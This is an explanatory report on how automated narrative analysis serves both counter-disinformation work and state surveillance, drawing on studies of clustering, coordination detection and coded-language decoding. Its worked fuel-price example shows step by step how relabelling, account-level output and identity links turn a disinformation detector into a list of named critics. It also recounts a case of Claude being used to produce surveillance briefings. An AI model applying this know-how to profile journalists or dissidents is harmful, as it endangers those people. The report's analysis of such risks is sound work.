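# Dual-use risks of automated narrative analysis in intelligence gathering and influence operations

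## What is automated narrative analysis, and why is it called dual-use?

Automated narrative analysis uses software to find, group, label and track narratives, which are stories that recur across many news articles and social media posts. People call it dual-use because counter-disinformation teams use it to expose covert propaganda, while security services use the same methods to find and profile journalists and dissidents, and propagandists use them to plan and steer campaigns.

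The overlap is easiest to see in the digests this work routinely produces of stories that make a government look bad. *RESIST 3*, Pamment's handbook for British government communicators, gives a sample digest about an invented vaccine scare. One row covers the story "Government hiding data on severe reactions in trial participants", which appears in 900 posts, up 52% in a day, and is listed as false because the trial data are in peer-reviewed journals. The digest names outlets such as the BBC and the Telegraph but no individuals. It recommends briefing health workers and journalists, and giving the platforms data on coordinated accounts.

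Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a user in China, probably a contractor with government clients, who had the company's Claude model produce the same kind of digest from 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity and rewrote it in official vocabulary, so that "Taiwan government" became "Taiwan authorities". The resulting briefings listed dissidents, activists and foreign media as threats to stability, and some recommended enforcement actions that only a state could carry out.

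Both documents list unwelcome stories, assess each one and tell officials what to do. The comparison somewhat favours the British side because it sets a template of best practice against Chinese briefings from actual practice. But Pamment, who wrote the template, also tells communicators to note which journalists and influencers, if any, are picking up a false story. That is a small step from aggregate output (a result about a narrative or a population) towards person-level output (a result about a named person or account).

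### Narratives, claims, topics and frames

In this report, a narrative is a recurring story about who did what and why, which many differently worded texts can share. Researchers define the term differently depending on what they want to build. *A Survey on Event-based News Narrative Extraction* (2023) treats narratives as systems of related stories with coherent themes, which suits software that links events. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann, 2026) emphasises persuasion.

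"A new government bill proposes a tax cut" is a claim that anyone can check, and its topic is the tax cut. Calling the cut a "stimulus" or a "giveaway to the rich" frames it. A narrative is the longer story that the frame supports. The "stimulus" frame supports a story in which the government returns money to families, they spend it, and everyone prospers, while the "giveaway" frame supports one in which the wealthy gain and schools lose funding. A hundred posts can carry one of these stories even if none of them tells it in full.

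Frame and narrative are the terms people most often confuse. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) quotes the standard definition of framing, from the communication scholar Robert Entman, in which a writer selects some aspects of reality and makes them more salient in order to promote a particular problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. A frame defined this way already contains part of a story, but the same frame can support different narratives. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) discusses a news article that covers climate change through polar bears. By default, that frame casts the animals as victims and humans as villains, but this article says the bears are doing fine and scientists are misleading the public. Software that sorted articles by topic, or by whether they mention polar bears, would group this one with appeals for climate action.

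A narrative is a story about many facts, so it is rarely true or false in the way a claim is. Pamment writes that narratives are often not literally true and instead express the distilled beliefs of a community. Correctly identifying a narrative in a post therefore does not show whether the post is false or whether its author is sincere.

The category also has unclear boundaries. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues tested models on a set of news articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine. The human annotators who had labelled that set reached agreement of only 0.449 on the main narratives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was much higher, about 0.8 on a different but comparable scale, when annotators labelled diplomats' tweets and had at most six narratives per region to choose from.

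### What a covert message hides

"Covert messaging" covers three kinds of concealment, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Sponsors can hide their role in a message, as when a foreign state pays for a website that looks like a local newspaper. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) reports that states and their proxies now create inauthentic news outlets and online personas almost continuously. Pamment gives the example of False Façade, a Russian-led operation with at least 23 such websites aimed at readers in France, Britain and the United States. Proof of sponsorship usually comes from domain registrations, hosting and payments rather than from the text.

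A message can hide the coordination behind it, as in coordinated inauthentic behaviour, where accounts act together while misrepresenting who runs them. Typical clues are identical posts, simultaneous release and many recently created profiles. The posts may still be accurate. Honest people also coordinate, and a trade union that asks its members to post the same sentence at noon leaves some of the same traces.

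Finally, people can hide a message's meaning in coded language. Neo-Nazis write "88" for "Heil Hitler". Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, because censors block the real date. A system that learns to read one of these codes can learn to read the other.

Narrative analysis works on text, so on its own it mostly helps analysts understand meaning. It can show that five hundred accounts are telling the same story, but this is weak evidence that somebody organised them, since people also repeat stories because they believe them. To learn more, an analyst needs data on timing, accounts and ownership. An analyst also can't infer much about motive from concealment, since a paid troll and a frightened dissident may both post under a false name.

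### Who uses it, and for what

Platforms want to find and remove accounts that break their rules. Researchers want samples and trends they can publish. Newsrooms want leads, such as where a rumour began or who owns a suspicious site. Brands want warning of a boycott or a false story before it reaches their customers.

Election bodies want to detect interference early. For the 2024 British general election, according to Pamment, teams across government produced periodic joint reports on narratives and on evidence of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and agreed in advance on thresholds for a joint response. EEAS analysts, who do similar work on foreign campaigns, want to trace each campaign to its infrastructure and the state behind it. They counted 540 incidents and 10,500 channels in 2025, and attributed 35% of the incidents to Russia or China.

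Militaries want to know what the people around them believe and what an adversary is telling those people. Police want warning of disorder and sometimes want to identify suspects. Intelligence services may want to track the same trends as everyone else, but they also want to find agents to unmask, sources to recruit and, in some states, critics to watch.

These users differ in whether they need names. An analyst who only wants to know if a rumour is growing can discard the account names after counting the posts, but platform moderators and detectives need to keep them. Output that identifies individuals is therefore not proof of repression, though it is hard to repress individuals without it.

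### What "dual use" means here

The term "dual-use" is best known from export control. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of the EU regulation, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military purposes. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) object in *Thorny Roses* that this definition fits only some language technology. Narrative analysis supports their objection, because a police officer who uses it to sort opposition newspapers by theme has no military purpose.

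They propose defining dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts developed without harmful intent. This excludes accidental harms, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tools whose main purpose is harmful from the start. It seems sensible to distinguish a rumour tracker that somebody uses against dissidents, which is dual-use under this definition, from a tool built to track dissidents, which is simply harmful.

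Kaffee and colleagues count "violence" as harm but exclude "sanction", meaning violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a penalty for breaking a regulation. Read literally, this exclusion would excuse a state that jails a blogger under its own law against rumours. They can hardly intend that, since respondents to their survey named government surveillance as a harm. Research rules at the University of Illinois avoid the problem by defining dual-use research more loosely, as legitimate work whose products people can use for benevolent or harmful purposes. Under that definition, nobody has to decide first whether the harmful user counts as malicious.

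Weapons and pathogens are the usual models for thinking about dual use, but they are misleading for automated narrative analysis. The US health department's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, published by ASPR, covers life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. A stricter July 2026 policy has since replaced the American rules and bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", as the training provider CITI Program explains. Such rules apply to things regulators can identify, such as a physical sample, a grant or a short list of laboratories.

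Narrative analysis involves much less that can be controlled. The inputs are mostly public, although some security services add closed sources such as private chat groups. Researchers publish the methods. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues, for example, put their prompts and scripts online and ran their classifiers on openly available models, using hardware with less than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory.

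The benign and harmful uses differ in the target, the label and what somebody does with the result. Small changes to all three would turn the vaccine digest from a public health product into a police one. A list of exile newspapers would replace the vaccine keywords, "politically sensitive" would replace "false", and the response would be to question the author rather than brief health workers.

The label may be the easiest of these to change. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues gave a language model a title and a short description of each narrative, with no training examples, and had it sort texts by narrative. One of their categories, "Discrediting Ukraine", covers statements that undermine the legitimacy, actions or intentions of Ukraine or Ukrainians. If the description named another government instead, the model could use it to find that government's critics.

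The one real difference between the labels is whether they require evidence about the world. An analyst who writes "false" should give the reader a reason, and the British template has a place for it, but writing "politically sensitive" requires only knowledge of what officials dislike.

Language researchers do not seem to have regarded this part of their field as especially risky. In a 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, they rated text mining 2.7 out of 5 for vulnerability to misuse, the lowest score of any area listed, although the one harm that respondents named for it was surveillance. The ranking is only suggestive, because the survey had 48 complete responses and some areas had as few as three.

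### From press cuttings to language models

The earliest forerunner of automated narrative analysis is the press-cuttings service. Pamment recalls when staff cut stories out of newspapers and kept them in a binder. Commercial services later counted likes and shares, then added estimates of sentiment and maps of who passes what to whom.

Military funding arrived in 2011, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called Social Media in Strategic Communication. Research Live's *Darpa sees social media as new theatre of information war* (2011) put the budget at more than $40 million. The programme's goals, reproduced by the Computing Community Consortium (2011), included tracking the spread of ideas and of deceptive messaging, and recognising influence operations across sites. To illustrate the need, the agency gave an example in which social media users called for an attack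 on the place where a man was rumoured to be staying. Authorities who happened to be watching put out messages that defused the situation.

That programme included both sides of the dual use from the start. It covered "counter-messaging" as well as detection, although DARPA's *Social Media in Strategic Communication* specifies that the counter-messaging should use truthful information. The same page lists the ability to "analyze narratives and their participants" among the hoped-for results, which means analyzing people as well as narratives.

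In China this work is called *yuqing*, usually translated as public opinion monitoring. Anthropic defines it as the party-state's term for tracking and managing online sentiment, and managing is as important a part of it as tracking. The work long depended on human labour, and Chinese state media reported in 2013 that about two million people worked as internet opinion analysts. There is also a market for the technology. Anthropic describes another Chinese operator who drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms, aimed at government bureaus.

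Western firms built a parallel industry, now often called "narrative intelligence". In *Combating disinformation with AI* (2021), Lange and Lechterman listed Blackbird AI, Cyabra and Graphika among the tools then available, and said that governments, companies, charities, journalists and researchers were turning to AI for such work. They also pointed out that none of the underlying methods could by itself establish that something was disinformation as they defined it, because none assessed harm.

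Language models then removed much of the remaining labour. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) wrote that sifting large collections of text for surveillance had once taken millions of human analysts, whereas a language model could become an accurate classifier after seeing only a few examples. Such classifiers might detect political dissent at scale, making it easier to identify and censor dissenters. They gave the example of a user asking a model to flag any content that criticises the government. They classed the risk as "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet shown how likely it was in practice. By 2026 models no longer needed even a few examples, as the experiments with written descriptions show. Anthropic has since documented Chinese and Iranian state-linked users using a commercial language model for this purpose.

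## How do the tools work, and what turns a detector into a surveillance system?

Automated narrative analysis software collects posts and articles, picks out claims, turns the text into numbers, groups similar texts into narratives, labels the narratives, links accounts that act together, and then produces a report. An operator can turn this software into a surveillance system by changing three settings, without training a new model. The operator can change the label to flag criticism instead of deception, change the output to list accounts instead of narratives, and link those accounts to identity records to get names.

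### From web pages to narratives

*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) describes a system that covers most of the sequence. It follows news stories across 4,076 English-language websites, about half rated good for factual reliability and the rest mixed or poor. A crawler visited every site daily from January 2022 to July 2023 and collected 29 million articles. Choosing the sites also determines who can be watched, since the system can't find stories on unlisted sites.

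Some systems then pick out claims, or statements that can be checked. Hanley and colleagues mention one that ranks tweets by how much they merit a fact-check. Their own system skips this step and cuts each article into passages of at most 100 words, because a passage that short often contains a single idea. This works well for studying how stories travel, but fact-checkers still need the claims because they have to tell readers exactly what is wrong.

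An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they have few words in common. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the score. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) point the same way and score 1. The score is 0.8 for (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and 0 for (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which have no nonzero entries in the same position.

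The system then groups passages that score above a threshold. Hanley and colleagues chose 0.50 because their model agreed best with human judgements about whether two articles covered the same story near that value. An algorithm called DP-Means puts each passage in the closest existing cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough, so the number of stories doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The researchers discarded clusters in which at least half the passages came from one website, since these were often page headers or author biographies, and were left with 146,212 stories.

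These stories are narrower than narratives. The system treats Ron DeSantis entering the presidential race as one story and Nikki Haley overtaking him in the polls as another. An analyst still has to decide whether a hundred such stories form a narrative.

To label a cluster, the system pulls out words that are unusually common in it and has a language model write a summary. A separate model estimates stance, which is whether a passage supports, opposes or is neutral towards something it mentions. Stance matters because cosine similarity mostly reflects subject matter, so an article praising a vaccine and one attacking it can end up in the same cluster. Other tools label propaganda techniques, or identify who is portrayed as the hero, the villain and the victim. *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues, 2026) traces both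 approaches. Hanley and colleagues leave it to journalists to judge whether a story is true.

Their system also looks for websites that copy each other. An algorithm called NETINF uses the order in which sites published each story to infer which site probably got it from which. This exposed a group of 338 websites, with names like southindynews.com, that looked like local newspapers. The researchers investigated further and found that one company, Metric Media, owned and ran them all.

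### Linking accounts that act together

On social media, the equivalent is a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins two accounts that did the same thing, such as sharing the same post, even if they don't follow or reply to each other. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains that this is useful because people who design a covert network may leave few visible ties between its accounts.

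Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, use a simple version. For two accounts *u* and *v* and a time window *T*, the weight of the line between them is the number of different posts that both accounts reposted within the window:

$$w_T(u,v) = |\{p : u \text{ and } v \text{ both reposted } p \text{ within } T\}|$$

If two accounts repost the same nine posts within one five-minute window, the link between them has a weight of 9. A second algorithm then searches for groups of accounts that are more strongly linked to each other than to other accounts.

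The results depend heavily on the length of the time window. Panayiotou and colleagues tested windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 verified influence operations. With short windows, the groups made up mainly of campaign accounts contained few bystanders, but some slower campaigns almost never showed up. Long windows caught more of the slow campaigns but also included ordinary users who had shared the same posts.

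Researchers disagree about whether windows should overlap. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) warns that fixed windows can miss up to half of the possible connections unless the analyst slides them along in overlapping steps. Panayiotou and colleagues found that overlap made little difference, but they merged neighbouring windows before looking for groups, which may already have solved part of the problem.

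A tight group isn't evidence of deception, because protest movements and public campaigns coordinate too, as Panayiotou and colleagues stress.

Busy accounts cause a different problem, because two people who each share hundreds of popular posts will overlap by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by counting how often each account used each hashtag, link or retweeted post, and multiplying each count by ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, an item used by ten of them gets a weight of 6.9, while one used by half of them gets 1.1. The cosine similarity between two accounts then mostly reflects the rare items they share.

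The researchers next estimate how much similarity to expect by chance. They simulate 100,000 pairs of accounts that are as active as the real pair but draw their items at random from the common pool. The p-value is roughly the share of simulated pairs at least as similar as the real one.

In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74, so a detector that used only a similarity threshold would have treated them alike. But the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, which made chance an unlikely explanation for its similarity. The busier pair had a p-value above 0.9, which means that more than 90% of random pairs with that much activity would have looked at least as similar.

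The best-performing version of the method multiplies an account's p-values across item types and across all the accounts it overlaps with, then ranks accounts by the result. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this score is not a true probability, because the pieces of evidence aren't independent. The method also doesn't account for topics or communities, so two devoted fans of the same football club might look coordinated.

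In the last step, the operator chooses what each row of the report represents. Hanley and colleagues report on stories and websites, while Silva and colleagues rank accounts, which is what platform moderators need. Coordination detectors compare accounts, so they usually produce account-level results even if the published report omits them.

### What language models changed

Until recently, building a classifier for a subject such as vaccine rumours meant labelling hundreds or thousands of posts by hand, then doing it again for the next subject or language. The stance model that Hanley and colleagues used could handle subjects it hadn't seen in training. But the researchers stuck to English, partly because they lacked a good enough model for other languages, and they had too many passages to send to a service such as GPT-4 or Claude.

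An operator can now describe the label in ordinary words, as Fraile-Hernández and colleagues did for narratives, and this also works for disguised language. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a written guide to the ways people disguise meaning, plus four examples, and had them look for disguised phrases in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. All three did better than classifiers trained on labelled posts, although those classifiers were fairly basic. The researchers then used the same guide, unadapted, on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews. It worked better than every other guide they tried, although two of the three models were much less accurate than in English.

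The need for training data also used to slow down anyone who wanted to repurpose a classifier, because they had to find annotators and explain the new label to them. Cost still limits how much text a large model can process, but an operator can first narrow down the text with cheap keyword searches or embeddings.

### Eight posts about a fuel price

Suppose a government raises the price of petrol overnight and its counter-disinformation desk collects these eight posts. All the details and scores are invented.

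| Post | Source | Time | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New account | 09:00 | The minister's brother owns the fuel depots. That's why you pay more. |
| 2 | New account | 09:01 | The minister's brother owns the fuel depots. That is why you're paying more! |
| 3 | New account | 09:03 | Why do you pay more for fuel? The minister's brother owns the depots. |
| 4 | Journalist | 10:15 | Petrol rose 20% at midnight, the ministry has confirmed. |
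| 5 | Journalist | 11:40 | Company records show the minister's brother has a stake in one of the country's nine fuel depots. |
| 6 | Resident | 12:05 | Filling the van with petrol now costs me a day's wages. Does anyone in government buy their own? |
| 7 | Resident | 12:30 | First petrol, next bus fares. They are robbing us. |
| 8 | Resident | 18:20 | Two hours in the petrol queue while the minister's brother gets rich. |

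The desk first picks out the claims. The 20% rise is true. The claim that the brother owns the depots is false as stated, because he has a stake in only one. "They are robbing us" is an opinion that nobody can check.

The software then turns the posts into vectors and compares them. Posts 1, 2 and 3 have similarity scores above 0.95 with each other. Posts 5 and 8 score about 0.6 with those three, which is enough to join their cluster. This produces two narratives, one about the minister's family profiting from the rise (posts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8) and one about what it costs ordinary people (posts 4, 6 and 7).

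The desk uses the label "deceptive" for making a false claim while hiding who is behind it. Posts 1, 2 and 3 make the false claim. They also appeared within three minutes of each other, but one shared message is weak evidence of coordination. So the desk checks the accounts' earlier activity and finds 14 more occasions in four days when all three posted the same thing within five minutes. Nothing similar links the journalists or the residents.

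The report has one row for each narrative. The row about the minister's family lists five posts, three of them from a coordinated group, and gives the correct figure for the brother's stake. The recommended action is to publish the ownership records and report the three accounts to the platform. The row about the cost of petrol describes a real grievance, with no recommended action against anyone. The only account names the desk shares with outsiders are the three it reports to the platform.

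The journalist's accurate report about the depot is in the same cluster as the three fake posts, so even this well-behaved desk has to label individual posts as deceptive rather than whole narratives. Otherwise, it would tell its government that a true and embarrassing story was disinformation.

### Changing the three settings

Now the operator replaces "deceptive" with "critical of the government". The software collects the same posts and forms the same clusters, but it flags seven posts instead of three, leaving out only post 4, which just reports the price. All seven flags are correct because each of those posts reflects badly on the government, so a more accurate model would not protect the people who wrote them. The operator also no longer needs to check who owns the depots, because the software now flags criticism whether or not it is true.

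Some published classifiers already apply labels that could be used for surveillance. Revilla and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,000 Telegram messages about COVID-19, and tested it on another 1,000, to separate conspiracy theories from legitimate criticism of mainstream views. They argue that a classifier should show why it flagged a message so that there is a basis for appeal. But their classifier also identifies messages that criticise mainstream views, which it labels "critical". *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks* (2021) describes another system, which finds social media posts about offline collective action. Its developers used it to study protest under Chinese censorship, but a police force could use the same posts for surveillance.

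Next, the operator sets the software to report on accounts instead of narratives. The report now has a row for each of the seven accounts that posted criticism, and the software can add up each account's history. If it ranks them by the number of critical posts in the past year, the journalist who found the depot records is likely to come first, because scrutinising the government is part of the job. The three new accounts have only four days of history.

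Account-level output also lets analysts guess at views people haven't stated. Hanley and colleagues estimated each website's political leaning from its stances on other subjects, and classed 88% of the Metric Media sites as right-leaning although those sites rarely wrote about either party. This is reasonable for a network of websites, but the same calculation on a resident's posts would assign that person an opinion they had never expressed.

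*Look behind the Censorship* (2021) describes users of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, who reposted material that was later censored. They were more likely to be men and tended to have fewer followers. These findings describe a population and name nobody, but they came from data on individual accounts and could be used to build a profile of whom to watch.

Finally, the operator connects the accounts to identity records. In some countries these records already exist. Ji and Knight (2018), in *Creative Language Encoding under Censorship*, note that Chinese social media users must register with their real names, addresses and phone numbers. With such records, the operator can name the three residents in the example. The journalist, who wrote under a byline, was already easy to find. The records may not identify who is behind the three fake accounts, because whoever set them up had a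 reason to register them under false details.

| Settings | What comes out |
|---|---|
| "Deceptive", by narrative, no identity link | Two narratives, with three posts flagged |
| Label changed to "critical of the government" | Two narratives, with seven posts flagged |
| Unit also changed to the account | Seven accounts, ranked by how often they criticise |
| Identity link also added | One journalist and three residents by name, and three accounts that may have no usable name |

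The original system flagged only the three covert accounts, but with the new settings it flags everyone else and may miss those three.

Each change has legitimate uses on its own. A government that counts critical posts without recording who wrote them is doing something like an opinion poll, and platforms and prosecutors can have good reasons to single out accounts or people. Changing all three settings together produces a list of critics, although the first two changes are enough for people who post under their own names.

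Unlike the other settings, the identity link usually requires data that the public can't get. An operator can change the label and the unit without outside help, but connecting pseudonyms to people on any scale generally takes help from a platform or a state.

### Why coded language is the hardest step to confine

In the fuel example, the operator had to change the label to turn the detector on critics. A detector of coded language may not need a new label, because "has a hidden meaning" describes both an extremist's post and a censored citizen's post.

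Extremists and some politicians use dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to most people but have a second, often bigoted, meaning for an in-group. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched Reddit and the records of the US Congress for phrases from a glossary of 340 dog whistles. They found about seven million passages, but many were innocent. For example, "soy" can mock liberal men as effeminate, but it usually refers to the food. So they gave GPT-4 the phrase, its coded meaning and a set of ten sentences, and asked which sentences used the coded meaning. They did this three times for each set and kept only the consistent answers. They obtained 16,550 coded examples from a sample of about 100,000 passages.

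Ji and Knight want to help people get past censors by using code words. Chinese internet users, for example, called the politician Zhou Yongkang "Master Kang", after a brand of instant noodles whose name shares a character with his. Much of their paper is about how software could invent better code words, but it also describes decoders that find code words in Chinese posts and work out whom they refer to, along with public datasets for testing these decoders.

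In both tasks, a phrase has an ordinary meaning and a hidden one, and the software has to tell from context which is meant. If a censor had put "Master Kang" and Zhou's name into the prompt that Kruk and colleagues wrote, the model could have separated posts about politics from posts about noodles.

People also use the same methods to hide meaning, whatever their reasons. Firoozfar and colleagues sorted these methods into 11 classes that deliberately leave out subject and motive, which is partly why their guide worked on material as different as TikTok captions and Chinese reviews. Many of the methods also appear in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), which lists the ways Weibo users disguise sensitive posts. The table pairs examples from these studies and from Ji and Knight.

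| Method | Used to hide a crime or get round a platform's rules | Used to get past a state censor |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname for a person | "The professor" for Osama bin Laden | "Master Kang" for Zhou Yongkang |
| Initials | "Keep Yourself Safe" for a phrase urging suicide | The first letters of a Chinese phrase in Roman spelling |
| Reversal | "deew" for "weed" | Chinese characters in reverse order |
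| Added symbols | "coc@!ne" for "cocaine" | Symbols between Chinese characters |

A fixed list of extremist codes limits what a detector looks for, but anyone who can edit the list can change the target. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a list-based detector for Chinese. It compares posts with a list of toxic words and a map of characters that sound alike, so it can recognise an insult that somebody has respelled with different characters. Because the tool needs no training, a censor could replace the insults with the names of banned events without changing anything else.

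Lists also go out of date, because users drop a code word once outsiders have learned it. Kruk and colleagues found people using "terrorist" as a slur against liberals, a meaning their glossary lacked. To keep up, a detector has to recognise codes that nobody has listed yet, and one that can do this for extremists can probably do it for dissidents too. The developer therefore has to choose between a fixed list, which is easier to confine to its intended targets, and a more general detector, which stays useful as codes change.

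The software could also flag a coded phrase only if the author means harm. Judging intent is difficult even for dog whistles. When Kruk and colleagues checked their results by hand, most of the remaining mistakes were cases where someone mentioned a coded meaning without endorsing it. In one, Representative Cynthia McKinney was warning that the campaign against terrorism might become a war on Islam. A detector could make the same mistake with a Chinese journalist who explained the "Master Kang" joke to readers.

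Judging intent usually requires more information about the author, such as their past statements and group memberships. Kruk and colleagues recorded the speaker and party for every example from Congress, and the forum for every example from Reddit. This raises few concerns when the speakers are politicians on the record. But a tool that did the same for ordinary users, even to avoid accusing them unfairly, would be building files on individuals.

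## How well do they find covert campaigns, and how often do they flag ordinary speech?

Automated narrative analysis is useful for finding suspicious groups of accounts and websites for people to investigate, but it makes too many mistakes to determine on its own who belongs to a covert campaign. The best system in a 2025 competition scored 0.438 out of 1 at identifying the detailed narratives in English news articles. Detecting covert accounts is also difficult because they are rare. If they make up one account in a thousand, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts will produce about ten false alarms for every covert account it catches.

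### What defenders gain

The tools are most valuable when there is more text than anyone could read. In Hanley and colleagues' study, for example, the software picked out the Metric Media sites from thousands of others. But it had no information about ownership, so the researchers had to find out who ran the sites.

Studies by Panayiotou and colleagues and by Silva and colleagues showed that software can also pick out the accounts in a campaign. But both tested it on accounts that investigators already knew about, so they can't show how many campaigns investigators have missed. Those may well be the ones that avoid identical posts and tight timing.

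In *Piloting the Integration of AI-Driven Detection Methods to Counter Disinformation*, Stampe and Grimme (2026) asked 14 practitioners in Germany, Austria and Switzerland what they thought of these tools. The interviewees' employers included armed forces, police, a federal agency and private monitoring firms. Each interviewee tried a dashboard containing more than 110,000 X posts about climate change. Despite its title, the study did not trial the tools inside organisations or measure their accuracy.

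The interviewees mainly used AI to sort and filter posts, and analysts checked the results. The interviewees were already familiar with charts of activity over time and maps of who interacts with whom. One armed forces project manager liked the idea of comparing posting times with working hours in different countries. Opinions of automatic summaries were more mixed. The summaries gave a "quick and dirty" overview but often didn't show which posts they drew on, which makes them hard to use when a decision needs legally robust evidence.

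Law and access to data often mattered more than the quality of the software. Public agencies often avoided AI tools altogether because they had unanswered questions about where the tools stored data and how developers had trained them. Methods that work on X don't always work on other platforms. Telegram users are often anonymous and hard to link to each other, and text analysis is of limited use on TikTok.

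Interviewees in security roles cared more about identifying particular actors and linking content across platforms than about popular hashtags. This makes sense for someone trying to stop a threat, but it means that even legitimate users push the tools towards output about individual people.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which research teams build software for the same language tasks. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on online news about climate change and the war in Ukraine, in five languages. Teams could enter any of three subtasks. One was to identify the roles of people and organisations in an article, such as victim or conspirator, and another was to explain the article's dominant narrative in a short text. The most relevant subtask here was to label each article with all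 the narratives it contained, choosing from dozens of detailed ones such as "The West is Russophobic".

The organisers gave each article an F1 score, which penalises both wrong labels and missed ones, and then averaged the scores:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{missed}}$$

The English test articles had about three correct labels each. Suppose a system gives such an article two labels, one right and one wrong. It has missed two correct labels, so it scores 0.4. The best English system did only slightly better than this on average.

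| Language | Best F1 score | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.438 | 0.388 |
| Bulgarian | 0.460 | 0.642 |
| Portuguese | 0.480 | 0.385 |
| Russian | 0.518 | 0.415 |
| Hindi | 0.535 | 0.379 |

Random guessing scored 0.022 or less, so the best systems clearly did better than chance. But the annotators who produced the correct answers often disagreed, and their agreement fell below the recommended 0.667 in every language. Curators settled the disagreements, so a system could lose points for choosing a label that one of the annotators had chosen. The teams used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Newer models would probably do better, but they wouldn't resolve disagreements among trained readers about what a text means.

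The Hindi score is probably less impressive than it looks. Only 40 of the 99 Hindi test articles appeared in the subtask on explaining the dominant narrative, which suggests that most of the others fitted no listed narrative and were labelled "Other". A system that often answered "Other" would do well on such a set but badly elsewhere. The winning Hindi team scored 0.165 or less in every other language, which fits this explanation.

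A perfect score would not show that a system can detect deception, because the climate labels include "Criticism of institutions and authorities" and "Criticism of climate policies", which apply to plenty of honest journalism. The organisers also favoured articles that seemed relevant and persuasive, and checked each one by hand. An analyst who ran the same software on a normal day's news would give it many more articles on other topics, and it could wrongly label any of them.

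Fraile-Hernández and colleagues did nearly as well as the winners on the English articles without giving their models any training examples. They ran four models five times each, kept the labels that won a majority vote, and scored 0.400, which would have put them fourth. When they kept every label that appeared in any of the 20 runs, the score fell to 0.196, probably because a single stray answer could add a wrong label. An agency worried about missing something might well choose the second setting.

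Some texts remain hard to label even after many attempts. In one tweet from the researchers' set of diplomatic messages, an EU official describes working on the coronavirus response and phoning Giuseppe Conte to express support for the Italian people. Annotators labelled the tweet as supporting the narrative that the European Union is "an avant-garde political actor". Only one of 160 predictions matched their label, but the other 159 weren't obviously wrong.

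SemEval's 2026 competitions included two related tasks. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) is about how similar stories are to each other, while Task 10 was to decide whether a Reddit comment expresses a conspiracy belief. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Macko, 2026) describes an entry that began as a detector of machine-written text. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026) reports a 12th-place finish with a score of 0.769. This is much higher than the 2025 scores, but the measure is different and the task is far easier than choosing among dozens of narratives.

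The same team scored much lower, at 0.225, when it had to mark the exact words naming the actor, the action, the victim, the evidence and the effect. Those roles also appear in comments that are merely critical. "The minister hid the report and patients died" has an actor, an action, victims and an effect, and could be a conspiracy theory or the finding of a public inquiry.

### Telling conspiracy theories from criticism

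Revilla and colleagues' software labels English Telegram messages about COVID-19 as "conspiracy" or "critical". It first turns a message into vectors and checks every stretch of up to five tokens (words or pieces of words) for mentions of people, groups and things. It then builds a graph connecting mentions that seem to belong to the same interaction, and a classifier uses the graph to label the whole message.

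The "counterfactual" part estimates how much each mention contributed to the label. For mention *i*, the effect is the probability of "conspiracy" for the full graph *G* minus the probability once the mention has been blanked out:

$$\tau_i = P(\text{conspiracy} \mid G) - P(\text{conspiracy} \mid G \text{ without } i)$$

For example, if blanking out "the health ministry" lowered the probability from 0.84 to 0.54, the effect would be 0.30. The software ranks the mentions by effect and keeps only enough to reach the same label. On average, it could discard 75% of the mentions. A moderator or the person who wrote the message can then look at the few that remain.

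The classifier labelled 928 of 1,000 test messages correctly. The researchers report an F1 score of 0.93, although their scores for the two labels average 0.92. The result is about level with the best earlier system (0.919) and slightly above an ordinary language model trained on the same messages (0.897). Judging from the published scores, the classifier wrongly labelled about 34 of the 655 critical messages as conspiracy theories, or 5%, and missed about 38 of the 345 messages that were conspiracy theories.

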